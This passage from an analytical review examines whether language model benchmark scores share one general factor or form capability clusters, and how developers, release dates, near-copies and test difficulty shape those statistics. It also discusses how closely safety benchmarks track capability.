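Badly matched neighbours would weaken this effect, and randomly chosen ones would reverse it. But the better the method works, the more it hides unusual strengths. If a model programs much better than its overall level suggests, the method will give it an ordinary score on any programming test it hasn't taken, unless its neighbours share that strength.

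This objection counts against Epoch AI's result more than against the existence of a general factor, because the first component is larger in tables that need little or no filling:

| Data | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first component or general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Sha and Zhao, Open LLM Leaderboard | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| Zhang and colleagues, models as released | 61 | 24 | 70% |
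| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

Epoch AI's share of about half is the smallest despite the filling, probably because its benchmarks are more varied. The shares in the table may partly reflect how similar the tests are, since most consist of short text questions.

### What would follow for indices and safety benchmarks

If scores consisted of one general factor plus noise, a single index could capture everything benchmarks can measure about a model's abilities. Adding benchmarks would only make the index more precise.

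Such an index separates strong models from weak ones well but is less reliable for choosing among the strongest. Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard random weights 10,000 times, and a different model came first in 38% of cases. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models on the leaderboard's mathematics test. That is in the top tenth, but someone who needs a model for mathematics could choose a much better one.

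Benchmarks can rank models differently even when the first component is very large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that the first component explained 95% of the variance in a set of cybersecurity tests. But two benchmarks that test how well models score software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models quite differently, with a tau of 0.29. For attributing attacks to attackers, tau was 0.24. The benchmarks used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers. If all the tests had been standardised, a 95% share would require an average correlation of about 0.95, so a few tests with widely spread scores may dominate the component. It may instead mostly reflect which tasks are hard for every model.

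A safety benchmark that closely follows the general factor measures little else, and its scores will rise whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains as progress in safety. In it, Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated the first component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. This component accounted for 71% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as a capabilities score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

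Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences, which developers often count as tests of alignment, correlated highly with capabilities. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities.

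They compare these figures with the average correlation of 0.68 between pairs of capability benchmarks. A closer comparison is the correlation between a capability benchmark and the component, which is typically about 0.84 when the component explains 71% of the variance. MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena shares less than 40% of its variation in rank with the component, so much of what it measures could be specific to it. A high correlation also doesn't show that safety and capability are the same thing, since developers with more money can invest in both.

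A low correlation alone doesn't make a safety benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because noise lowers correlations too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) therefore checked whether different safety benchmarks agree when they test for the same harm. It ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers. The choice of benchmark and scoring method most affected the ranks of the models in the middle, and one model tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

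## The view that real capability clusters remain

The opposing view adds a third term to the score:

score = a × g + b × s + e.

Here s is a narrower ability, such as mathematics, that raises scores on only one group of benchmarks. Those benchmarks form a capability cluster. General ability g and the benchmark's own remainder e are defined as before.

If this view is right, benchmarks in the same group should correlate more strongly than their loadings on g can explain. Some changes to a model should also raise one ability while leaving another unchanged or lowering it. The second result is harder to explain without separate clusters, because a change in g alone moves all scores in the same direction.

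### Three factors in early language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3 and early systems from Cohere and Anthropic. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, lower than in most later tables.

A procedure that weighs goodness of fit against the number of factors favoured three. Together, they explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of an ordinary text). The method rotates the factors so that each task depends mainly on one of them, and it allows the factors to correlate. A general factor therefore doesn't appear separately, but shows up in the correlations between the three:

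| | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with comprehension | 1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with language modelling | 0.43 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with log model size | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with instruction tuning | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

If one general factor produced all three correlations between the factors, it would be almost identical to the comprehension factor and would account for only about 26% of the variance in reasoning and 19% in language modelling.

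The individual correlations also break the rule for four benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics tests, have a correlation of 0.96, and so do HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, two tests of common sense. The product of these two correlations is 0.92, but the product of the correlations between GSM8K and HellaSwag (0.50) and between MATH and OpenBookQA (0.65) is only 0.33.

The second kind of evidence comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuned models were better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. This makes sense because tuning moves a model away from its original task of predicting text. Comparing versions of the same model also shows the drop in language modelling. For the three smaller sizes of GPT-3, the tuned versions scored 1.1 to 3.5 points lower than the originals on the language modelling factor, while their reasoning scores differed by at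 most 0.05. But these small models were all near the bottom in reasoning, so their scores had little room to fall.

This study's weakness is that a few models produce most of the differences in scores. The two largest InstructGPT models, OpenAI's tuned versions of GPT-3, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning and account for 78% of the variance in those scores. No other model scored above 1.04. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the variance. Model C causes the same problem in the invented table.

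The three-factor model also fitted poorly, with a Tucker-Lewis index of 0.61 (0.95 or more is a good fit). Burnell and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found nearly the same groups. But this analysis used the same 29 models, so it can't show whether the factors would still appear without the unusual models.

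### Eight factors from 44 benchmarks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, built a larger table by testing 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 benchmarks. They used factor analysis and kept eight factors, which they named with the help of language models:

| Factor | Examples of benchmarks with high loadings |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Recognising paraphrases, judging film reviews |
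| Entailment and bias | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another |
| Long documents | Summarising news, answering questions about a text |
| Truthful instruction following | Avoiding common misconceptions |
| Specialised knowledge | Medical and science questions |
| Social and ethical judgement | Recognising toxic comments |
| Precision | Faithful summaries, mathematics |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Difficult science questions |

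The number eight came from requiring each factor's eigenvalue to exceed 1 and the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. Neither criterion accounts for chance. In a random table of this size, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1.

Noise is less likely to satisfy the criteria together. Suppose the table contained only a general factor and independent noise. For the first eight components to explain 85% of the variance, the general factor would have to explain about 75%, and the eighth eigenvalue would then be about 0.5. This is evidence against the one-factor view, but the calculation treats the 60 models as independent, and they come from only 24 families. With 24 independent models, the eighth eigenvalue would be about 0.9, so the evidence that all eight factors are real is weak.

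Some individual factors are also weak. The highest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so this factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any benchmark. On truthful instruction following, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, so one model out of 60 accounts for 46% of the variance in scores on that factor.

Another problem is that the factors partly follow answer format. Most tests in which a model chooses among given answers load on the first, second and sixth factors in the table, while most that require written answers load on the third, fourth and seventh. A language model graded the written answers, so its biases could also make those tests correlate. But format doesn't explain everything, because recognising paraphrases and judging entailment load mainly on different factors even though both are yes-or-no tasks about pairs of sentences.

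The factors help predict scores. Maimon and colleagues left out each of 20 models in turn, estimated its eight skills from its scores on 12 benchmarks, and used those skills to reconstruct its scores on all 44. The mean squared error was about 0.1, whereas guessing the average would give about 1 with standardised scores. When they derived the factors only from older models, the error for the newest models rose to between 0.32 and 0.42.

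A single general factor can also predict a model's missing scores, so accurate predictions alone don't show that there are eight abilities. Maimon and colleagues found that their factors predicted better than principal components did. A comparison with a single factor would test more directly whether the additional abilities matter.

Maimon and colleagues also compared the skills with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, using the 13 models that had both kinds of data. The average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, lower than the 0.86 for a plain average of the benchmark scores. The entailment and bias factor had a correlation of −0.81. They suggest that people penalise the cautious answers that these tests reward, but the factor may instead measure some other difference between the models.

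### Abilities that grow at different rates

If mathematics and common sense are separate abilities, they may respond differently to increases in model size and training data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 285 models from 170 families, using the same 12 benchmarks as Wang. It counted the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as separate families.

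In their statistical model, each family has its own starting level in each skill. The skill then changes with the logarithms of the number of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns) and the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A benchmark score can depend on several skills.

Cai and colleagues chose the number of skills using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion improved sharply from one skill to three and levelled off after four, so they chose four. This is evidence against a single factor, although the penalty for complexity assumes that the statistical model describes the data reasonably well.

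For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, their estimates imply these gains, in standard deviations of the differences between families:

| Skill | Doubling the parameters | Doubling the training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Instruction following | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Common sense | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 0.45 | 0.31 |

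Doubling the parameters has about half the effect of doubling the tokens for mathematics, but about twice the effect for common sense. The standard errors are too small to explain this difference. A single factor could affect some benchmarks more strongly than others, but the ratio between the two columns would then be the same in every row. The ratios for mathematics and instruction following are nearly equal, so these estimates don't separate those two skills.

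The contrast greatly affects how a developer would divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training data. For a budget of 4 × 10²¹ operations, the best choice is 0.07 billion parameters and 9.5 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 4.5 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. Both answers lie at the edge of the range that Cai and colleagues allowed, so they are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

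Comparing the chat and base versions of Yi 1.5, a set of models from the Chinese company 01.AI, shows a difference between skills more directly. The chat versions were clearly better at following instructions but hardly differed from the base versions in the other three skills. Because the chat versions started from the base models, differences in size or original training data can't explain this result.

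The estimates for training tokens are less reliable. Models in the same family often train on the same amount of text, so these estimates rely heavily on comparisons between families. Newer families tend to train on more text, but that text may also contain more mathematics, which could explain part of the apparent effect of training on more text.

The names of the skills also depend on a choice by the researchers. For each skill, they required one benchmark to measure only that skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense and BBH for reasoning. This makes the skills easy to interpret, but it means the data alone did not identify these four abilities.

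### More dimensions among strong models

Another argument for clusters is that strong models differ from one another in more ways than models in general do. In Wang's table of 12 benchmarks, the effective dimensionality is 2.1 for all 295 models but 4.8 for the 148 with the highest average scores. Among these stronger models, the second component separates reasoning tests (BBH, MuSR, GSM8K and MATH) from tests that Wang calls knowledge-heavy (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and Winogrande). Perhaps weak models differ mainly in general ability, and specialised abilities become visible only when it is high.

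Selecting models by their average score changes the correlations between benchmarks even if no specialised abilities exist. A model can reach the top half by doing very well on one benchmark and moderately on another, while models that do badly on both are excluded. Among the models that remain, a high score on one benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a high score on the other.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for two standardised benchmarks with normally distributed scores and a correlation of r. Their sum has a variance of 2(1 + r), their difference has a variance of 2(1 − r), and the two are independent. Keeping the half of the models with the highest sums reduces the variance of the sum to 36% of its original value and leaves the variance of the difference unchanged. The new correlation is

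(0.36(1 + r) − (1 − r)) / (0.36(1 + r) + (1 − r)).

| Correlation among all models | Correlation in the top half |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.19 |

Suppose, in the same calculation for 12 benchmarks, that a single general factor gives every pair a correlation of 0.65. The first eigenvalue is then 8.15 and the other 11 are 0.35 each, which gives an effective dimensionality of 2.1, as in Wang's full table. Keeping only the top half of models by average score cuts the variance of the first component from 8.15 to 2.96 and leaves the others unchanged. After standardising again, the effective dimensionality rises to 4.6.

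A single factor plus selection therefore explains nearly all of the increase. The observed value of 4.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 4.15 to 5.20, which includes the predicted 4.6. In Wang's smaller table of six benchmarks, the effective dimensionality rises from 1.9 to 2.9, but the same calculation predicts a rise to 3.5.

The division between reasoning and knowledge is better evidence of real capability clusters than the number of dimensions is. In the one-factor example, the remaining 11 components have equal eigenvalues, so chance would determine which benchmarks the second component separates. Selection by average score can make an existing division easier to see, but would not by itself make a division by subject more likely.

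However, the two groups also roughly match the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard that the benchmarks come from. Three of the four reasoning tests belong to the second version, and three of the four knowledge-heavy tests to the first. HellaSwag and Winogrande are also usually considered tests of common sense, not knowledge. The second component could partly reflect differences between the two versions, such as the difficulty of their tests.

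To examine the effect of model strength in more detail, Sha and Zhao ranked the 4,576 models of the Open LLM Leaderboard by their composite score on its six benchmarks and calculated the effective dimensionality for 500 models at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 on a plateau in the upper middle of the ranking, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Repeated random samples confirmed the difference between the plateau and the top. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers of the best models use more varied training strategies, some focusing on reasoning and others on knowledge or instruction following.

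These groups of 500 are also selected by overall score, and each covers a much narrower range than Wang's top half. If all the models in a group had the same average on six equally variable benchmarks, a higher score on one benchmark would require lower scores on others, and the 15 correlations between benchmarks would average −0.2.

This makes the low value on the plateau hard to interpret. Sha and Zhao attribute the decline to stronger positive correlations, but a narrow range of average scores pushes correlations toward negative values. Effective dimensionality uses squared correlations, so it is also low when two groups of benchmarks are strongly negatively correlated. The value of 1.40 may therefore reflect a sharp trade-off between two such groups. That would be structure beyond a general factor, but it would be clearest in the upper middle of the ranking instead of at the top.

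Selecting strong models by something outside the table, such as the computing power used in training, would make the comparison fairer. This would still weaken the correlations by narrowing the range of general ability. But if the selection depended only on general ability, it could not create a negative correlation between two benchmarks that share only that ability. Analysts who have only the scores can simulate a table with one general factor, select its top half in the same way, and check whether the real table has more structure than the simulated one.

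### Categories and single questions

The number of clusters also depends on whether the table contains scores for whole categories or for single questions. The function-calling test that Sha and Zhao clustered, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), is an example. They used the scores of 109 models to sort its 20 categories into seven groups:

| Group | Number of categories |
|---|---|
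| Choosing and combining several functions | 6 |
| Conversations with several turns | 5 |
| Simple function calls | 3 |
| Web search | 2 |
| Sensitivity to format | 1 |
| Recognising that no function is relevant | 1 |
| The same task with live data | 1 |

The table accounts for only 19 of the 20 categories, because the group sizes that Sha and Zhao give don't add up to the total. Some of the groups make sense. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript have correlations of up to 0.84, and the two web search categories have a correlation of 0.91. One of the categories about irrelevant functions correlates negatively with most of the others. A model that calls functions too readily could do well when a call is necessary and badly when it isn't.

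When Sha and Zhao analysed 1,000 individual questions instead of categories, almost all of this structure disappeared. The first component explained 81% of the variance, and the second component's share fell from 26% to 5%. The effective dimensionality was 1.5.

One possible reason is that the two tables give the categories different weights. Suppose 5 of the 20 categories measure a distinct ability but contain only 50 of the 1,000 questions. If every column has the same variance, these categories account for 25% of the total variance in the category table and 5% in the question table. Both weightings depend on choices by the benchmark's designers, who decided how to divide the tasks into categories and how many questions to write for each.

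The first component in the question table is also unusually large. It implies that two typical questions have a correlation of about 0.8, which for pass-or-fail questions means that most models pass nearly all of them or fail nearly all of them. This may be because some models can't write function calls in the required format. If so, the component would mostly separate models that can do this from models that can't, and would hide smaller differences among the capable ones.

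Sha and Zhao conclude from BFCL that category scores exaggerate the number of dimensions. But on MMLU-Pro, they find a lower effective dimensionality with scores for 14 subjects (1.1) than with single questions (6.8).

Averaging explains this reversal. Suppose general ability accounts for 20% of the variance in a single answer, ability in the subject for 5%, and luck and quirks of the question for 75%. Averaging 100 questions in the same subject divides the last component by 100 and leaves the other two unchanged. General ability then accounts for 78% of the variance in the subject's score, ability in the subject for 19%, and the rest for 3%. The effective dimensionality falls because most of the independent variation came from single questions, but the share due to ability in the subject nearly quadruples, which makes a real cluster easier to detect.

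Category scores are therefore often better for finding clusters, provided that the categories correspond to different abilities. Category labels don't reliably show whether they do. In BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Sha and Zhao compared 100 tasks that all used the same software library with 100 tasks spread across seven libraries. The effective dimensionality was about 18 for the single-library tasks and 19 for the others. Whether two tasks used the same libraries also barely predicted whether the same models solved them.

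## The view that the remaining structure reflects developers, dates and difficulty

The third view accepts that benchmarks stay correlated after the general factor is gone, but denies that narrower abilities are the cause. In the equation

score = a × g + b × s + e,

s would then stand for the habits of the company that built the model, the model's release date, or the difficulty of the test. Each of these can raise scores on several benchmarks together, which produces a group that looks like a capability cluster.

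The influence doesn't have to be very large. Suppose one company built a fraction f of the models, and its models scored δ standard deviations higher on two benchmarks than their general ability implies. This would add f(1 − f)δ² to the correlation between the two benchmarks. If the company built a quarter of the models, a δ of 0.77 would add 0.11, the full difference Epoch AI found between same-category and cross-category correlations. But one such company could explain only one category, so other companies, dates or difficulty would have to explain the rest.

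### A component that follows a company

Epoch AI's component analysis of late 2025 provides the clearest example. Its first component reflected general capability. Seven benchmarks accounted for over 80% of the squared weights in the second:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
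| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall in a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The analyst at Epoch AI first read this as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too. Agentic tasks require a model to carry out many steps on its own. A colleague looked at the list and said it was Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest values all came from OpenAI.

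The company label fits the component better than the subject label. OSWorld and OSUniverse usually require a model to interpret a computer screen, so they should fall on the same side as the picture and video tests if the component measured visual ability. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 are both among the bottom five models on the component, although GPT-5 is far more capable, so it doesn't simply separate strong models from weak ones.

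Still, the ten models are weaker evidence than they seem. The Claude models are successive versions of one product line, and so are most of the OpenAI models, so the list is closer to two cases than ten. Filling in missing scores could also have strengthened this borderline component, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. If only two Claude models have scores on a computer-use test, those scores can be used to estimate the rest.

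However, the contrast between the two companies has lasted. In 2026, Lee found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and slightly behind it in software engineering.

Epoch AI uses the component to ask whether general capability is one deep ability or many separate ones that developers pay for one by one. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models of that time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, so the coding work apparently did not fully carry over. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the "contingent" world of separate abilities. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as simulated tasks for particular industries, stronger evidence, but adds that such training might also generalise well.

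AI history has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Which world we are in matters for forecasts, because in the contingent world progress stays general only as long as developers can afford to work on everything at once.

### Contributors to a public leaderboard

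The Stanford-led study *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of developers on the scores of more than 4,000 entries in the Open LLM Leaderboard. It divided the variance in scores among the benchmark, the model's architecture, its deployment type (such as base model, chat model or merger of several models) and its contributor. The contributor label combines where an entry came from, how well its makers documented it and whether it remained available. Contributor accounted for 8.6% of the variance, architecture for 4.2% and deployment type for 1.9%.

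Most of that 8.6% can't create clusters. If a contributor's models are better on all six benchmarks, the first component absorbs the advantage. Groups can arise only from advantages that differ by benchmark, which Hardy and colleagues estimated separately. Adding up their figures gives this division:

| Source of variance | Share | Effect on the filtered correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in average score between benchmarks | 43% | None, because standardising removes them |
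| Contributor, architecture and deployment type, with the same effect on every benchmark | 27% | Little, because the first component absorbs most of it |
| The same three labels, with effects that differ by benchmark | 15% | Possible groups |
| Unexplained | 15% | Noise and whatever the labels miss |

So about half or more of the variance specific to particular benchmarks is associated with labels for who made a model and how. This supports the third view better than the 8.6% figure does, but it is less certain because few entries share any given combination of labels. Hardy and colleagues warn against relying on individual estimates of these combined effects. Benchmarks with widely spread scores also count for more in these percentages than they would if the scores were standardised.

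Hardy and colleagues stress that the differences between contributors come from training data, computing power and tuning methods that the leaderboard doesn't record, not from random noise.

### Fewer models than entries

Many leaderboard entries are variants of the same few models. Anyone can fine-tune an open model (train it further on new data), merge it with others by averaging their parameters, or compress it, and then submit the result. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traces 143 models to Qwen 2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

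Variants of a model also tend to score higher or lower together depending on which questions a benchmark happens to include. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this in one family of related models. The variants' overall scores had a correlation of 0.46 across random redraws of the individual questions and 0.92 across redraws of whole subjects of the MMLU benchmark.

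The average of k entries that all correlate at ρ carries as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent entries. For 143 entries, that is about 2.2 independent entries if ρ is 0.46 and 1.1 if ρ is 0.92. These numbers are rough, since other families may behave differently and the correlation between two benchmarks depends on more than averages.

If the leaderboard's 4,576 entries carried only as much information as 50 independent models, the uncorrected noise edge for its six benchmarks would rise from 1.07 to 1.81. Correcting for a first component that explains 76% of the variance lowers these edges to 0.26 and 0.44. Sha and Zhao's published figures imply a second eigenvalue between about 0.7 and 1.1, if the scores were standardised. That would exceed both corrected edges, so near-copies alone are not a reason to treat the second component as noise.

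Near-copies cause another problem that a higher noise edge doesn't solve. If one base model has an unusual pattern of scores, every variant repeats it. The resulting component can be large, and it can reappear whenever an analyst splits the entries at random, because both halves contain variants from the same family.

Models without any declared relationship can be similar too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

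| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

In the Hugging Face data, two models that were both wrong were about 7 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they had the same developer, and about 8 points more likely if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting these two models, and an analyst who removes near-copies by name would keep both.

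Some wrong answers are plausible to every model, so two models could agree on them without sharing an origin. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how often a pair would agree on each question by chance. It also measures how differently 38 models write, based on how well two models' replies to the same chat prompts compress together. On all ten sets of benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, even after controlling for accuracy and for the meaning of the replies. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22.

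These results suggest that a model's style and its mistakes have common sources across benchmarks. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The developer may therefore influence mistakes less among the strongest models than the examples of near-copies suggest.

### Levels and gains

Financial analysts correlate returns, which are changes, whereas benchmark studies usually correlate the scores themselves. Suppose two benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores on both rise steadily with each new model. If this trend has four times the variance of each benchmark's own noise, the correlation between their scores is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The correlation between their gains from one model to the next is 0, because the trend adds the same amount each time and only the noise makes the gains vary.

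If all benchmarks rose together, deleting the first component would remove the trend. But trends produce further components when benchmarks rise at different times.

Components can even appear in series that have no connection at all, as Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, proved for random walks. In a random walk, each step is random but the steps accumulate, roughly as daily returns accumulate into a stock price. For a large table of unrelated random walks with steps of equal size, component k has a share of the variance of

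6/(π²k²),

which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

A random walk changes direction slowly, so a few long waves describe most of its path. The first component is half a wave spanning the whole period, the second is a full wave, and later components are shorter waves. Almost every walk contains some of each wave, so component analysis finds these shapes even when the walks have no common cause.

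The economist Harald Uhlig had already run into this problem in 2009, according to *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024). He simulated unrelated series that changed as slowly as 245 real economic indicators. The components of the simulated data explained about as much variance as those of the real data. The match was so close that he first suspected an error in his code. The 2024 paper extends the proof to series that slowly return to their average.

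Onatski and Wang recommend always comparing results for levels with results for changes. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) use simulations to show how much this can help. They generated 100 unrelated series of 100 observations each, half of them random walks and half pure noise. In levels, the first three components explained 38% of the variance, and a standard criterion always found at least two factors.

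Hamilton and colleagues then predicted each value from earlier values in the same series and analysed only the prediction errors. The criterion correctly found no factors in any of 1,000 samples. The first component's share fell from 22.6% to 4.1%, close to the 4% expected under the Marchenko-Pastur law for a table of this shape.

Several companies release AI models in parallel, so the models don't form a single time series. An analyst can still pair successive models from the same developer, subtract the older model's score from the newer one's on each benchmark, and correlate these gains. If mathematics is a separate ability, some upgrades should raise several mathematics scores by more than the general improvement implies.

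The drawback is that each gain contains the errors of two scores. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a gain has an error variance of 50. If true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.7 between two benchmarks, the observed gains correlate at 0.7 × 25/(25 + 50), or 0.23. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, the correlation is 0.58. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, because both versions of a model answer the same questions and some of their errors cancel.

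An easier method is to subtract a fitted time trend from the scores, as Krakauer did. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did the same with newer data from July 2026, covering 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations (a model can appear several times with different reasoning settings). Release date explained half the variance in the first factor. In a three-factor analysis, the adjustment reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%.

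*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that release date alone explained 35% of the variance between systems on eight recent benchmarks from Epoch AI's table.

Dates therefore account for much of the general factor but leave a large part of it unexplained. Zhu points out that the part connected with dates isn't an artefact either, since later models have better data and training methods. Subtracting a straight line removes only steady progress and leaves slow, irregular swings like those in a random walk, so correlating gains is the stricter test.

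Dates can also appear in later components. Sha and Zhao analysed which of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified 134 AI agents had solved. They then looked for labels that matched the components:

| Component | Share of variance | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.5% | Agents that solve many problems from agents that solve few |
| Second | 7.3% | Agents from before 2025 from later ones |
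| Third | About 2% | Open models from proprietary ones |
| Fourth | About 1% | Problems in the software project Django from those in Sphinx |

Given one early and one late agent, the second component orders them correctly 97% of the time. Sha and Zhao attribute this to new ways of navigating code, which would make the component a real skill that spread at a particular time. Subject matter comes only fourth, which fits the third view, but the benchmark consists entirely of software problems, so its subjects vary little. Because Sha and Zhao chose the labels after seeing the components, the weaker matches could be coincidences.

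### Floors and ceilings

A single ability can produce two groups of benchmarks if some are easy and others hard. In this invented example, five models differ only in general ability, and the scores contain no noise:

| Model | General ability | Score on each of two easy tests | Score on each of two hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| W | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| X | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Y | 70 | 100 | 40 |
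| Z | 90 | 100 | 80 |

The two easy tests have a correlation of 1 with each other, and so do the two hard tests, but the correlation between an easy and a hard test is only 0.56. The first component accounts for 78% of the variance. The second accounts for the other 22% and separates the easy tests from the hard ones. An analyst who deleted the first component would find two perfect clusters, although every score depends on the same ability.

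Converting scores to logits helps when the scores are close to 0% or 100%, but neither logits nor ranks can recover the differences between models X, Y and Z on the easy tests, because all three have the same score.

Difficulty is closely tied to dates because scores on a benchmark rise from floor to ceiling as models improve. Zhu cites a review in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks had reached their ceiling, with older ones more likely to have done so. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The benchmark therefore hardly distinguishes among most models from before mid-2025, or among future models that match GPT-6 Astra. Its correlations with other benchmarks come mainly from models released within little more than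 a year.

FrontierMath Tier 4 also has a negative weight in Epoch AI's second component, which dates from a time when models still scored low on that benchmark. Logits magnify small differences near 0%, so a difference of a few solved problems could account for part of the apparent weakness of Claude models in mathematics.

Ceiling effects can also change the apparent number of dimensions. The effective dimensionality of SWE-bench Verified fell by 28% as the agents' average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. When Sha and Zhao kept only the 70 problems on which the variance between agents had barely changed, the decline disappeared.

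Both dates and difficulty affected the informal clustering of Epoch AI's table. The first attempt grouped the benchmarks by release date. The second kept 27 of 50 benchmarks and compared each pair using only models that had taken both. Three clustering algorithms consistently produced these four groups, which contain 24 of the 27:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Practical work | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebDev Arena, GDPval, APEX-Agents, chess puzzles |
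| Difficult questions below research level | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GeoBench, Epoch AI's own index |
| Facts and writing | DeepResearchBench, SimpleQA Verified, a creative writing test |
| Leftovers | FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, SimpleBench, VPCT, METR Time Horizons, GSO, SWE-bench Bash, WeirdML |

The leftover group cuts across subjects. It includes FrontierMath but not the two easier mathematics tests, and it includes GSO and SWE-bench Bash, two demanding software tests, but not SWE-bench Verified. The author's best explanation was that these are recent, difficult benchmarks that older models fail.

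The second attempt didn't fully remove the effect of dates. The author standardised each benchmark over whichever models had scores on it. A typical model from 2025 is well above average on a benchmark with results since 2023, but only average on one with results from 2025 alone. The distance between the two benchmarks is then large even if the models they share rank in the same order on both.

Apart from the chess puzzles, the benchmarks in the practical-work group cover related subjects, so dates and difficulty may not explain all of the grouping. An analyst can check for their influence by comparing the average scores and release dates of the benchmarks in each group. A stricter check is to repeat the clustering with only the benchmarks on which all the models score well away from 0% and 100%.

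### Specialisation and a correlation that changes sign

The effects of developers, dates and difficulty all depend on which models are included, and that choice can even change the sign of a correlation. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH and MuSR were positively correlated across all models but negatively correlated in a subset.

Sha and Zhao attribute this reversal largely to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which could hide a trade-off among models of similar size. But their figures don't support this explanation well:

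| Models | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of 188 | −0.635 | −0.625 |
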